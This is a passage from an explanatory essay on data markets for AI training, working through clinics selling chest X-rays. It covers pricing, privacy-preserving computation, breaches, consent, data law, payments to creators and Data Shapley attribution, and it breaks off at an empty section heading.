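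Castro Fernandez tested the algorithm in a user study and simulations, and reports that the safeguards were effective. They would be less useful for a clinic selling X-rays. A waiting period deters only a buyer that needs the data soon and can't get similar data elsewhere, and the platform has to recognize a buyer that returns under another name. The algorithm also learns from bids, and a clinic with three interested companies would receive very few.

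Customers can benefit from waiting even without an algorithm. A clinic might ask its first customer for $10,000, suggesting that few others will get the images. Once that customer has paid, the clinic gains by selling another copy to the customer's rival for $3,000. A customer that expects this will offer less at first or wait. Liu and colleagues argue that a company may therefore be unable to charge a monopoly price even if it is the only source of some data, because it can't commit to limiting later sales. An exclusive contract would solve this problem, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that exclusive deals cost more.

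### Sellers who undercut each other

Competition between clinics may not produce a stable price either. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) models a few sellers that each set a price per record. Every buyer has a fixed budget and spends it on whatever data give the most information per dollar. Buyers can buy part of a dataset, and one buyer's purchase doesn't reduce what the others can buy.

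This small example of their model uses invented figures. Four small companies have $1,000 each, and a large one has $4,000. The small companies value Clinic A's archive four times as much as Clinic B's, and the large company wants only A's. The prices below are for a whole archive.

| Step | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $4,000 | $990 | $4,040 | $3,960 |
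| A undercuts B | $3,950 | $990 | $7,950 | $0 |
| B undercuts A | $3,950 | $980 | $4,030 | $3,920 |
| After many more cuts | $1,970 | $490 | $4,010 | $1,960 |
| A raises its price | $4,000 | $490 | $6,040 | $1,960 |
| B raises its price | $4,000 | $990 | $4,040 | $3,960 |

At the starting prices, B offers the small companies slightly more for their money, so they buy B's whole archive and spend their last $10 on a fragment of A's. When A drops its price to $3,950, it becomes the better deal, and the small companies spend their entire budgets on A's data. The price cuts continue until A would earn more by charging the large company the full $4,000 and leaving almost half of the small companies' money to B. A then raises its price, B does the same, and the cycle starts again.

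In the worst case Chaudhury and colleagues found, at least one seller could always increase its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price. They also let sellers charge more for later records than for earlier ones. Such rising prices do not guarantee a stable outcome, but there is always a set of them at which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a flat rate.

Prices may settle more easily in practice. Chaudhury and colleagues simulated markets in news headlines with 5 to 20 buyers and 5 to 25 sellers. In every run, prices settled within 137 rounds, and no seller could then gain by switching to a flat rate. But all the buyers had the same budget, and each seller had a random portion of the same collection. The simulations therefore didn't include a large company that wants only one seller's data, the kind of buyer that caused the cycle described above.

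A seller with no competitors can also earn more by raising the price per record as a buyer takes more records. *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can bring in up to twice as much as the best flat rate. A clinic might charge $15 each for the first 200 X-rays and $25 each for the other 300. A buyer couldn't avoid the higher price by opening several accounts, as they could with most goods, because every account would get the same 200 X-rays. The result assumes that each extra record is as useful as the last. Extra X-rays usually help less and less, so buyers may resist paying more for the later ones.

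### Charging buyers for harm to their rivals

Posted prices do not reflect the harm that one buyer's purchase does to other buyers. Suppose three companies make competing X-ray software. Each can buy archive A, which would earn it $100,000 after it pays the clinic, or archive B, which would earn it $95,000. A company that buys A takes $50,000 of business from each of its two rivals, while buying B does them no harm. Each company makes $5,000 more by buying A, whatever the others do. But if all three buy A, each gains $100,000 and loses $100,000 to its rivals, so it ends up with nothing, when it would have made $95,000 if all three had bought B.

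Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, propose that the platform add a charge to each purchase:

charge = *α* × (estimated harm to others − estimated harm from others)

The platform chooses a value of *α* between 0 and 1. A company that suffers more harm than it causes gets money back, and the charges add up to zero, so the platform keeps nothing. If *α* is 0.1, a company that buys A pays $10,000 for the harm it causes. A is then worth $90,000 to the company, so it buys B instead. Once all three have switched, nobody pays a charge and each has $95,000.

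A tenth is enough here because A is only slightly better than B. In general, Hossain and Chen scale each buyer's possible gain, and the total harm that buyer can cause, to at most 1. They prove that the buyers' combined result falls short of the best possible by at most *n*(1 − *α*) plus an allowance for errors in the platform's estimates, where *n* is the number of buyers. With *α* at 1 and perfect estimates, there is no shortfall. They assume the harm depends only on what the rival buys. If it also depends on what the company has bought, which seems likely for direct competitors, the charge guarantees only an approximately stable outcome.

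Estimating the harm would be difficult because the platform would have to know how much business each company loses to the others, and the companies would have reason to exaggerate. The combined result also omits the clinics' income and the interests of the hospitals that use the software. Hospitals often gain when a company loses business to a better product, so the charge could protect the companies' profits while harming patients. The charge would also require an operator that sees every purchase, which 20 clinics selling separately don't have.

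### The X-rays under two pricing methods

Suppose the clinic's 500 images have an even chance of raising the classifier's accuracy by two percentage points or not at all. Each point is worth $18,000 to the company. The company spends $5,000 on the contract, and the clinic spends $8,000 on preparation. The two could agree on $20 per image or on $10,000 per percentage point gained. Either way, the clinic receives $10,000 on average.

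| Result after costs | Images help | Images don't help | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 per image | $21,000 | −$15,000 | $3,000 |
| Clinic, $20 per image | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Company, $10,000 per point | $11,000 | −$5,000 | $3,000 |
| Clinic, $10,000 per point | $12,000 | −$8,000 | $2,000 |

If both sides care only about averages, the clinic will refuse less than $16 per image and the company will refuse more than $26. With payment by improvement, the limits are $8,000 and $13,000 per point. But a startup that can't afford to lose $15,000 may refuse any reasonable price per image, and a small clinic that can't afford to lose $8,000 may refuse payment by improvement. They could share the risk by agreeing on $16 per image plus $2,000 per point. The clinic would then always recover its costs, and its average profit would still be $2,000.

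Measuring the improvement is a bigger obstacle. With only 100 test images, the standard error is 3.6 points. At $10,000 per point, that is $36,000, more than three times the average payment. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 5,100 test images, half as many as the company wants to buy for training. A price per image avoids this problem, but a clinic with careless diagnoses would prefer it too.

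Sometimes neither method works. If the company already has many similar images, the clinic's images may have only a one in four chance of helping. They are then worth $9,000 on average, or $4,000 after the cost of the contract, half of what the clinic needs. A sale is possible only if the clinic has already prepared the images for someone else, because it can then accept almost any price.

### Negotiating without a broker

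If five companies each buy directly from the same 20 clinics, they may have to negotiate 100 prices. A broker would negotiate 25: 20 with the clinics and five with the companies. Removing the broker could therefore quadruple the number of negotiations.

Clinics could avoid most of the bargaining by posting prices. But the listings in *DaDaDa* show that many sellers choose not to, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that buyers and sellers of AI training data still negotiate most deals one by one. A clinic that doesn't know what its X-rays are worth to a buyer may prefer to let the buyer make the first offer. The 20 clinics could agree on a common price, but competing sellers that fix prices together may break competition law. They could also let a marketplace set the price, as some already do, although the operator would then be doing one of the broker's jobs. Without posted prices or an operator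 that sets them, buying directly from the clinics takes more negotiation than buying through a broker.

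## Delivering the data and protecting the people in it

After agreeing on a price, a clinic can send the company a copy of its X-rays. Or it can keep the images and let the company's training program run on them. The company then receives a trained classifier without ever seeing the X-rays.

A copy is more useful to the company. Its radiologist can correct wrong diagnoses, its engineers can look at the images the classifier gets wrong, and it can train next year's version without paying again. The clinic takes on more risk because hackers may steal the copy or the company may resell it. A contract can forbid resale, but the clinic would have to discover the resale and prove it. Allen and colleagues point out that an altered dataset is much harder to recognize than a copied song.

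Some markets already bring the computation to the data. Ocean Protocol's software lets a buyer run a program on the seller's servers. Vana, which pools data that people export from services such as Reddit and Spotify, processes it in protected hardware.

Writing analysis programs for data you can't see is awkward. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, where they test a system built by OpenMined, the employer of most of them. Four outside researchers used the system to audit recommendation software at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Their programs analyzed more than 80 million data points without showing them any individual's records. They wrote the LinkedIn programs using mock data, but the real data was larger and messier, so they had to keep revising their analysis. The X-ray company would have similar trouble if, for example, one clinic stored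 its images as negatives.

### One sale, step by step

*PDS2* (Giaretta, Savvidis and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete market of this kind, though only as a design. Its intended sellers are individual owners of smart devices, but clinics could also sell through it. A sale to the X-ray company would go as follows.

1. The company publishes an offer. It specifies the images it needs, the payment, the training program and the conditions for starting, such as at least 15 clinics and 7,500 images. A smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain manages this one job.
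2. Software at each clinic compares the offer with descriptions of the clinic's images. If they match, it asks the clinic whether it wants to take part.
3. A clinic that agrees chooses a computer with protected hardware, which may be its own. It sends the images there with a certificate of consent.
4. The computer's operator registers the certificate with the smart contract, which records whose images the job will use.
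5. Once enough clinics have joined, the contract gives the signal to start. Each computer trains a classifier on its own images, and the computers repeatedly swap and merge their classifiers.
6. The company collects the finished classifier, and the contract pays the clinics and the operators.

The images stay off the blockchain, which stores only their hashes. Giaretta and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this kind of training, in which machines swap and merge models, on real networks or for large-scale deep learning.

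Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2023), in *A Decentralized Information Marketplace Preserving Input and Output Privacy*, describe the payment in more detail. The buyer deposits the money in the smart contract when publishing the offer, and the contract pays each seller automatically once the calculation has run. The company therefore can't take the classifier without paying the clinics. This design uses secure multiparty computation instead of protected hardware.

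The contract can act only on what the computers report to it, so it pays even for a useless classifier unless the offer included a test of quality. A bank could also hold the money until delivery. Allen and colleagues surveyed about a dozen blockchain markets for data and models and found it unclear what decentralization changes apart from payment.

### Proving that the data are real

Golob and colleagues require sellers to submit zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A clinic could use one to prove that its files have the right format, but not that the lungs belong to real patients or that the diagnoses are correct.

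Giaretta and colleagues suggest that devices sign their own data. An X-ray machine could add a digital signature and timestamp to each image, which would show where the image came from and make it harder to sell the same one twice. But manufacturers often don't provide signatures, because they don't design their products for selling data. Removing a patient's name also changes the file, so the software that removes it would have to sign the image again. Even a valid signature from the machine doesn't show whether the radiologist read the image correctly.

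Blockchain developers use programs called oracles to certify that data came from a particular website or database. Allen and colleagues point out that oracles have the same limit, since they can confirm where the data came from but not whether it is correct. A company that never sees the X-rays therefore has to rely on tests before the sale and on the clinic's reputation.

### What protection costs

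A trusted execution environment hides data from the computer's operator and prevents the operator from tampering with the program it runs. It also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A clinic can check the attestation before sending any images.

The cryptographic alternatives are much slower. The table combines figures that Allen and colleagues collected with a test by Wagh and colleagues.

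| Method | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Running a language model with 8 billion parameters | Less than 7% extra |
| Secure multiparty computation | Running a language model with 7 billion parameters | About five minutes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving that a model with 18 million parameters ran correctly | About a minute |
| Secure multiparty computation | Averaging one number from each of 1,000 participants | About 59 seconds |

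A token is a word or part of a word. At five minutes per token, a 400-token answer would take 33 hours. None of these tests involved training, so they don't show how long training would take the X-ray company. Its classifier is far smaller than a language model, but even scoring a batch of small photographs with SecDVA took more than two hours.

Protected hardware is faster because it relies on trust in the chip, but researchers have broken its protection several times. Chip makers designed it to withstand malicious software, not someone who can open the machine. To save time, current server chips encrypt identical data the same way, and the TEE.Fail attack exploited this by tapping the connection to the memory. A separate flaw in Intel processors, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, which could in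 principle approve a fake environment.

This is a problem for PDS2, in which almost anyone could run jobs. Giaretta and colleagues saw it as an advantage that most modern Intel processors had the necessary feature. But patients' X-rays would then be on computers whose owners can physically open them, and the chips are not built to protect data in that situation. A guarded data center would be safer, but a few large cloud companies would then process the data for a market that was meant to be decentralized.

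### What the finished model reveals

Even flawless hardware protects only the calculation, not the classifier that the company receives. The company can copy or sell the classifier, which may contain information about individual patients. A dishonest buyer could submit a program that stores X-rays in the classifier's parameters instead of learning from them.

A clinic might notice this if it could read the program, but PDS2 keeps the program secret to protect the buyer's methods. Giaretta and colleagues suggest that the computers running the job check the program for leaks. Wagh and colleagues' system lets data holders inspect the program before they agree to run it. This is safer for the clinic, but the company has to disclose how it trains its classifier.

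Golob and colleagues add noise to the result to achieve differential privacy. For any possible result, the guarantee is

probability with a given record ≤ *e*^*ε* × probability without it

If *ε* is 0.1, including a patient's X-ray can make any result at most 11% more likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1, and 148 times as likely if *ε* is 5. A smaller *ε* requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. The guarantee is weaker for a patient with several images in the collection.

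The *ε* values of successive jobs add up, so a clinic must cap the total to keep its promise to patients. Allen and colleagues note that each use then leaves less of that total for other buyers. If a clinic sets a limit of 1 and each training job uses 0.25, it can sell to only four buyers and must charge them an average of at least $2,000 to recover its $8,000 in preparation costs. If it sold copies of the data instead, it could spread that cost over any number of buyers.

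### Breaches and broker abuses

Supporters of direct markets are right that some brokers have done serious harm. The Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a report by Democratic staff in the US Congress, describes a 2021 case in which several brokers agreed to pay nearly $200 million after prosecutors charged them with knowingly selling data about vulnerable people, including the elderly, to scammers. In 2023, hackers took names, addresses and Social Security numbers from the broker National Public Data, affecting an estimated 270 million Americans.

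The committee staff estimate that identity theft after four large breaches, including those at National Public Data and Equifax, cost consumers $20.9 billion. They started from a survey in which 31.7% of people notified of a breach experienced fraud that year, and reduced this share by 10% for each later year. They then multiplied the number of victims by the share who typically lose money and by a median loss of $200.

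The result is very uncertain. The survey doesn't show that the breach caused the fraud, and some of those people would have been victims anyway. The four breaches add up to about 651 million people, nearly twice the US population, so the estimate counts many people more than once. On the other hand, a few victims lose far more than $200, and the median doesn't reflect those larger losses.

These cases also involve identity records. A thief can open a bank account with a Social Security number but not with an unnamed chest X-ray, so these cases are weak evidence about brokers of medical images. For X-rays, counting the organizations that hold them is more useful. In the table, each organization has an invented 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and a breach exposes every image it holds.

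| Route for 10,000 X-rays | Who holds them | Average number of copies exposed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Clinics, broker and company | 600 |
| Direct purchase of a copy | Clinics and company | 400 |
| Computation on the clinics' own machines | Clinics | 200 |

Direct purchase is safer here because there is one fewer copy of the images to steal. Splitting the images among 20 clinics limits how many one thief can take, but it does not by itself lower the average number stolen, since the 20 small risks add up to the same total risk as storing them together.

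Small clinics may also have weaker security than a broker, especially if they have to open their systems to strangers' programs. If that raised each clinic's risk to 5%, computation on the clinics' machines would expose an average of 500 images a year, more than direct purchase of a copy would at the original risk. The chance of a breach at one or more of the 20 clinics would rise from 33% to 64%.

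Buying fewer records exposes less patient data, whether the seller is a broker or a clinic. A broker with 50,000 X-rays could sell the company only the 10,000 it needs, but the broker would still hold the other 40,000. If the company buys directly from clinics, the other 40,000 stay with them, though the company's search may have revealed something about those X-rays.

### Consent and resale

In PDS2, data holders approve each use in advance, whereas the people in a broker's files may not know the broker exists. But this approval protects data holders only if they understand what they are agreeing to.

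In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Wu (2025) tested how people react to the prospect of resale. The 1,188 participants, mostly students, each answered 50 questions about their personality. They then chose the lowest price, from $0.01 to $2.99, at which they would release the results, with identifying details, to strangers in the study. They could also refuse. Each participant decided under four sets of conditions, and Wu carried out one of those decisions.

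| What Wu told participants | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| One person would receive the data | 21% |
| Thirty people would receive the data | 29% |
| One person would receive the data and could profit from it | 37% |
| The recipient or recipients could profit by selling the data to someone else | 39% to 42% |

When Wu mentioned resale, the odds that participants refused to share their data were 2.8 times as high overall, but only about 1.6 times as high in their first decisions, before they had other conditions to compare. Those who still agreed asked for $0.39 more on average than when Wu did not mention resale. Exposure to more people doesn't explain the increase in refusals, because participants were more willing to share with 30 recipients than with one who could resell.

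In the experiment, 23% of all participants agreed to share their data with one person but refused when they learned that the person could sell it. This supports markets that prevent resale, since more people may take part in them. It also shows that people can consent without knowing how their data might be used. Under the simplest conditions, 79% released identifiable personality scores for $2.99 or less.

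Patients may see little difference between a direct sale and a sale by a broker. A hospital that sells X-rays to the company regards the sale as direct, but patients gave the hospital those X-rays for treatment, and it is now profiting from them. Wu's participants disliked something close to this, and a market in which only hospitals give consent does not address their objection. If patients had to approve each sale themselves, they might get so many requests that they stopped reading them.

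### When one person's sale reveals another's data

Consent is also limited because one person's data can reveal information about someone else. Economists call this a data externality. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show that this externality lowers the price of data and leads people to share too much.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's levels of a health risk have a correlation of 0.9. If Ana sells her data, the buyer can use it to predict Ben's risk. The buyer can explain 81% of the variation in Ben's risk, which is the square of the correlation (0.9² = 0.81).

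Ben values his privacy at $10. If that value falls in proportion to what the buyer already knows, he has only 19% of it left to protect, so he would sell for $1.90. If he refused, he would still lose $8.10 worth of privacy and receive nothing.

If Ana also values her privacy at $10 and expects Ben to sell, she will accept $1.90 too. The buyer can then get both people's data for $3.80, although they would have wanted $20 in total if neither expected the other to sell. A low price is therefore weak evidence that people care little about privacy.

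Weaker correlations have smaller effects, but they add up. At a correlation of 0.5, one other person's sale reveals 25% of the variation and lowers Ben's price to $7.50. If ten people sell, each with a correlation of 0.5 with Ben and with each other, their sales reveal about 45% and his price falls to $5.45.

These sums assume that people lose privacy in proportion to how well a buyer can predict them, which is a simplification. The effect is probably strong for genetic data, which relatives share, and weak for a single chest X-ray. But an insurer could use a classifier trained on thousands of X-rays to assess anyone whose image it obtained, including people who never sold one. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it hides whether a particular person took part but preserves the general pattern that the buyer paid to learn.

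Data externalities arise with or without a broker, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem. They propose a trusted mediator that alters people's data before passing it on, so that it no longer reveals information about those who chose not to share. This would add an intermediary to a market that is meant to avoid them.

### What the law requires

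California gives people more control over brokers than over direct sellers. Residents can use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to send one free request to every registered broker. Francis explains that a resident enters details such as names and email addresses, which the system hashes, and that each broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and deletes any that match.

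The platform opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start complying on August 1. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, brokers must check for requests at least every 45 days and delete the data within 45 days of finding one. The penalty is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. In October, CalPrivacy, the agency that runs the platform, confirmed in its *DROP FAQ* (2026) that brokers were processing requests.

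Before DROP, people had to find each broker's own form. The congressional staff questioned five companies about code that kept search engines from showing pages with opt-out forms or links. Four removed the code, and the fifth, Findem, did not reply. Few people have used DROP so far. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) reports that more than 300,000 Californians signed up in the first five months, which is less than 1% of the state's population.

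A deletion request through DROP does not reach a hospital that sells its own patients' X-rays, because the broker registry does not include such hospitals. A patient treated at four hospitals would have to contact each one, and US health privacy law gives patients no general right to have their records deleted. Deleting an X-ray from a broker's or hospital's files also does not remove what a classifier has already learned from it.

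That federal law, HIPAA, generally requires a hospital to get a patient's written authorization before selling identifiable records. Once the hospital has removed identifying details to the law's standard, it can sell the images without asking. Anonymization is therefore the main protection for patients in the running example, and it works the same way whether the buyer is a broker or the company.

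Some other US rules do depend on whether data is sold through a broker. From January 2027, Vermont will require brokers to verify who their customers are and what they want the data for. New Jersey requires businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers to register, with fees of $5,000 to $1.5 million. Under the definitions that Francis quotes, a business that sold the same data directly to a developer would not have to register.

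A Justice Department rule applies to direct sellers as well as brokers. It prohibits Americans from selling large amounts of sensitive data to buyers linked to China, Russia or four other countries, even if the data are anonymous. For health data, the threshold is more than 10,000 people within a year, but the rule adds up sales only between the same seller and buyer. A broker that sold a Chinese company X-rays of 12,000 patients would break the rule. If 24 clinics each sold the company X-rays of 500 patients, they would all stay below the threshold, although regulators could treat the arrangement as evasion.

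In the European Union, health data need a strong legal basis, such as explicit consent, whether they are traded through a broker or a decentralized market. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, also regulates neutral intermediaries that connect data holders with buyers. An intermediary must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity. It may not use the data for its own purposes or make its prices depend on whether a customer buys its other services. These rules do not cover a typical broker that improves data and licenses them under its own name.

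In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making this system voluntary and replacing the requirement for a separate legal entity with a looser separation between services. Anyone setting up a marketplace for X-rays would need to check whether that change has taken effect. Under the original rules, the operator could not use the hospitals' images to train its own classifier.

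## Paying the people who produced the data

Supporters of direct markets say that the people behind the data would earn more if no broker took a share. In the running example, a clinic makes $2,000 on 500 X-rays after paying for their preparation. If it gave all of that to the patients, they would get $4 per image. Removing the broker could add at most $6, the broker's markup on each image, and only if the company let the clinic have all of it and direct dealing cost nothing extra. A second buyer would help more, because the clinic would already have covered its preparation costs and could pass on the full $20. But with or without a broker, the clinic doesn't have to pay patients anything unless its contract requires it.

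### What public deals pay creators

Jia and colleagues list 73 publicly reported AI data deals, only six of which include a share for the people who produced the data. The only published figure among those six is $2,500 a book for HarperCollins authors. Fifteen of the deals without a share have published amounts, which total $677.3 million. The amount is unpublished for 57 of the 73 deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major publicly reported deals and count seven that pay the original creators.

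| | List of 73 | List of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2016 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Deals that pay creators or share revenue | 6 (8%) | 7 (29%) |
| Main contents | News, images, academic writing, users' posts | Text, but also music, video and expert work |

The shares differ mostly because the lists contain different things. Musicians and filmmakers often sell their own work, while journalists and Reddit users usually don't. The shorter list also includes entries that are not data sales, such as Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, Salesforce's purchase of Informatica and a set of free public datasets. Without those three, a third of the entries pay creators. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the 17 other deals reward only intermediaries, but they mark several of them as "partial" or "unclear" in their table.

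The $677.3 million combines one year of Google's payments to Reddit with five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp, so it is neither an annual nor a lifetime total. It also includes $100 million from four deals with the image library Shutterstock, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe as having a royalty fund for contributors. Four of the 73 "deals" are lawsuits, including the one between the New York Times and OpenAI.

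Creators may receive less than the six deals with a share suggest. In two of them, the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata promise a share to news publishers, who may not pass it on to their writers. Rob Kelly, who keeps his own list of licensing deals, said on a podcast that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

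Some of the researchers have commercial ties. Luis Oala, who led the work on the longer list with Ruoxi Jia, works at Brickroad, which hosts the list on its website. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work at Open Data Labs, and Kazlauskas co-founded the data-pooling network Vana, which stands to gain if existing deals look unfair to creators. The deals are public, so readers can check them, but the researchers decided what counts as paying a creator.

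Neither list compares direct sales with sales through a broker. Most of the sellers are aggregators, meaning publishers and platforms that already hold other people's work. Many of the deals that do pay creators also go through an intermediary. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with the author. Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to pressure from the journalists' union. In these cases, creators were paid because they had a contract or a union.

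### Sixty million dollars among Reddit's users

Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit reported an average of 267.5 million weekly users and 73.1 million daily users in the last quarter of 2023. If Reddit passed all of this money on, each weekly user would get about 22 cents a year, or 82 cents if it were split among daily users only. Many users only read, so if one weekly user in ten wrote all the posts and only those writers were paid, they would average $2.24 a year.

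A company that paid a 30-cent bank fee on each 22-cent transfer would spend more on fees than on the payments themselves. To give every weekly Reddit user $10 a year, Google would have to pay almost $2.7 billion, about 45 times what it pays now. Reddit also sells to other AI companies, including OpenAI, but a few more deals the size of Google's current one would not raise each user's share much.

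Reddit's users already get free use of the site in return for their data. Jia and colleagues do not reject this exchange, but they want the market value of the data made explicit, which could lead to services that pay users when their data is used outside the service. They also predict that people who get nothing from AI will contribute less. They have no measurements to support this, and people wrote on Reddit for years without expecting money.

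Individuals can earn much more when a buyer wants their particular work and can't easily replace it. HarperCollins authors get $2,500 a book. Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers over unauthorized copies came to about $3,000 a book, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. At the reported $1 to $4 a minute, a filmmaker with 100 hours of unused footage could get $6,000 to $24,000. At €0.30 to €2 per track, a musician with 50 songs would get only €15 to €100.

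Experts can also earn money by creating new data. Mercor finds specialists for AI developers and pays them by the hour to write or check training examples. Its revenue was running at about $450 million a year in 2025, including its own fee. This is closer to freelance work than to selling data, and experts have to keep working to keep earning. A radiologist could make good money this way by rereading a company's X-rays. The patients have nothing comparable to sell, except perhaps those with a rare disease.

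### Dividing the money by contribution

Once a buyer has agreed on a total price for data from several sellers, the market must divide the money among them. Equal division ignores differences in quality, so the market could instead pay each seller according to how much its data improved the model. The obvious method is to remove each seller's data in turn, retrain the model, and pay the seller according to the loss in accuracy. This fails when sellers' data overlap. If two clinics have identical archives, removing either one makes no difference to accuracy, so both would get nothing.

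Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a rule called Data Shapley, which adapts a 1953 result by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the sellers arriving one at a time, with the model retrained after each arrival. A seller gets credit for the improvement at the moment it arrives. Its payment is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival:

payment to *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)]

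Here *n* is the number of sellers, *S* is a group of sellers that doesn't include *i*, and *V*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The sum runs over every such group, and the fraction is the chance that exactly that group arrives before *i*.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for Shapley's formula using three conditions. Data that never change the model's performance should earn nothing. Two sellers whose data always make the same difference should earn the same. If the buyer tests the model on two tasks, a seller's value for both together should be the sum of its values for each. Other rules also meet these conditions, including the method of removing one seller at a time, but only Shapley's formula meets them and makes the payments add up to the value of the full model.

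Unlike the measures for ranking sellers, Data Shapley can penalize wrong diagnoses. When Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabeled examples in three datasets, the method ranked those examples among the least valuable. They also valued 22 British health centers by how much each center's records helped to predict disease. For colon cancer, the center in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the best predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham people with and without the disease were about the same age, which may have misled the model. Paying each center strictly by its value would mean charging Nottingham for its data, even though its records may have been accurate.

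The exact calculation for 20 clinics requires training about a million models, one for each of the 2²⁰ possible groups. A market can instead estimate the shares by sampling random orders of arrival. A bound in *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) implies that about 14,800 orders would be enough to be 95% sure that every clinic's share is within five percentage points of the exact answer. That is still nearly 300,000 training runs, but the bound covers the worst case, and fewer would often be enough.

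Companies that pay people for personal data may use much simpler rules. Zhang and colleagues describe Reklaim, which bases payments on how much data people share, what the data are worth to the company, and its revenue, expenses and profit. Sellers therefore have to trust the company's accounts.

### How copying defeats the rule

Suppose two sellers, A and B, have identical data worth $100 to the buyer. Whoever arrives first gets all the credit, so each receives $50 on average. A then opens a second account and lists the same data again. Each of the three identical datasets now arrives first a third of the time, and A owns two of them, so A gets $66.67 on average and B gets $33.33, although the buyer has gained nothing.

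Each extra account adds to A's total, but by less than the one before. A third account would raise the total to $75 and a fourth to $80. With a fee of $10 per extra account, the second would still be profitable, but the third would lose money. Honest sellers with a good reason for separate accounts would also pay the fee.

Agarwal and colleagues propose cutting each payment according to how similar the seller's data are to everyone else's:

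adjusted payment = Shapley payment × *e*^(−*λ* × total similarity to other datasets)

Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for identical data, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The proof uses *λ* = log 2, so each identical dataset elsewhere in the market halves the payment.

| Rule | A receives | B receives | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley, one account each | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 |
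| Data Shapley, A has two accounts | $66.67 | $33.33 | $0 |
| With the penalty, one account each | $25.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| With the penalty, A has two accounts | $16.67 | $8.33 | $75.00 |

A now loses $8.33 by copying. But the sellers receive only half of the buyer's $100, even when both are honest. If the platform kept the other half, it would take a larger share than the broker in the running example. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the money and remove the reward for copying.

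In a market for one kind of data, the penalty could take away nearly all of the sellers' pay. If 20 clinics' archives each had a similarity of 0.5 to all the others, the rule would divide every payment by about 724, and the clinics would share $276 instead of $200,000. Agarwal and colleagues had in mind varied data streams, such as counts of shoppers in different stores, where most sellers' data would resemble that of few others.

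Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, point out that the penalty also doesn't stop a seller from copying data to hurt a rival. In the table, copying loses A $8.33 but loses B $16.67, which might be worthwhile for A if the two compete elsewhere. Their solution changes how the market estimates a model's performance when some data are missing. The usual estimate fills the gap using whatever related data remain, so a copy can be credited for what the original contributes. Theirs fills the gap without using that relationship, and they prove that copying then brings no gain. They developed the method for regression models that combine measurements from several sources and tested it on wind power forecasts, so it would need more work before it could divide payments for X-rays.

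Another approach is to pay nothing for copies. In an experiment in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), the original data's share under Data Shapley fell to one-half when the market added a set of exact copies, and to one-third when it added a second. The proposed alternative kept the payment for the original unchanged and paid nothing for the copies, while still rewarding new versions that improved the model. But the market has to know which dataset came first, and a dishonest seller would lie about that.

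### Splitting data without copying it

A seller can also cheat without making copies. If Clinic A has only images of pneumonia and Clinic B has only images of healthy lungs, a classifier needs both, and each clinic gets half of the $100. If A splits its archive between two accounts, and the classifier needs both parts as well as B's images, the three accounts are equally essential. Each gets a third, so A again receives $66.67.

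Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no market can both apply Data Shapley exactly to every account and prevent people from gaining by using false names. They suggest grouping copies and near-copies of data, calculating one payment for each group, and dividing it among the group's accounts.

In a test on artificial data from eight sellers with 60 examples each, a seller who copied data across several accounts received 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Data Shapley. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times, so copying lost money. But a seller who split its data among three accounts without copying received 1.60 times the honest payment under Data Shapley and 1.61 times with grouping. Only perfect knowledge of who owned each account removed that gain. Loose grouping raised the payment to 1.84 times the honest amount because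 it put unrelated honest sellers in the same group as the cheater, who took several shares of the joint payment.

False names are a small problem for the X-ray company because it signs contracts with 20 licensed clinics and knows who they are. The risk is much greater in a market where anyone can create an account, including many of the blockchain markets meant to let ordinary people sell data. Such a market would have to verify identities, and someone would have to run the checks and be trusted with the results.

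### What people say they would accept

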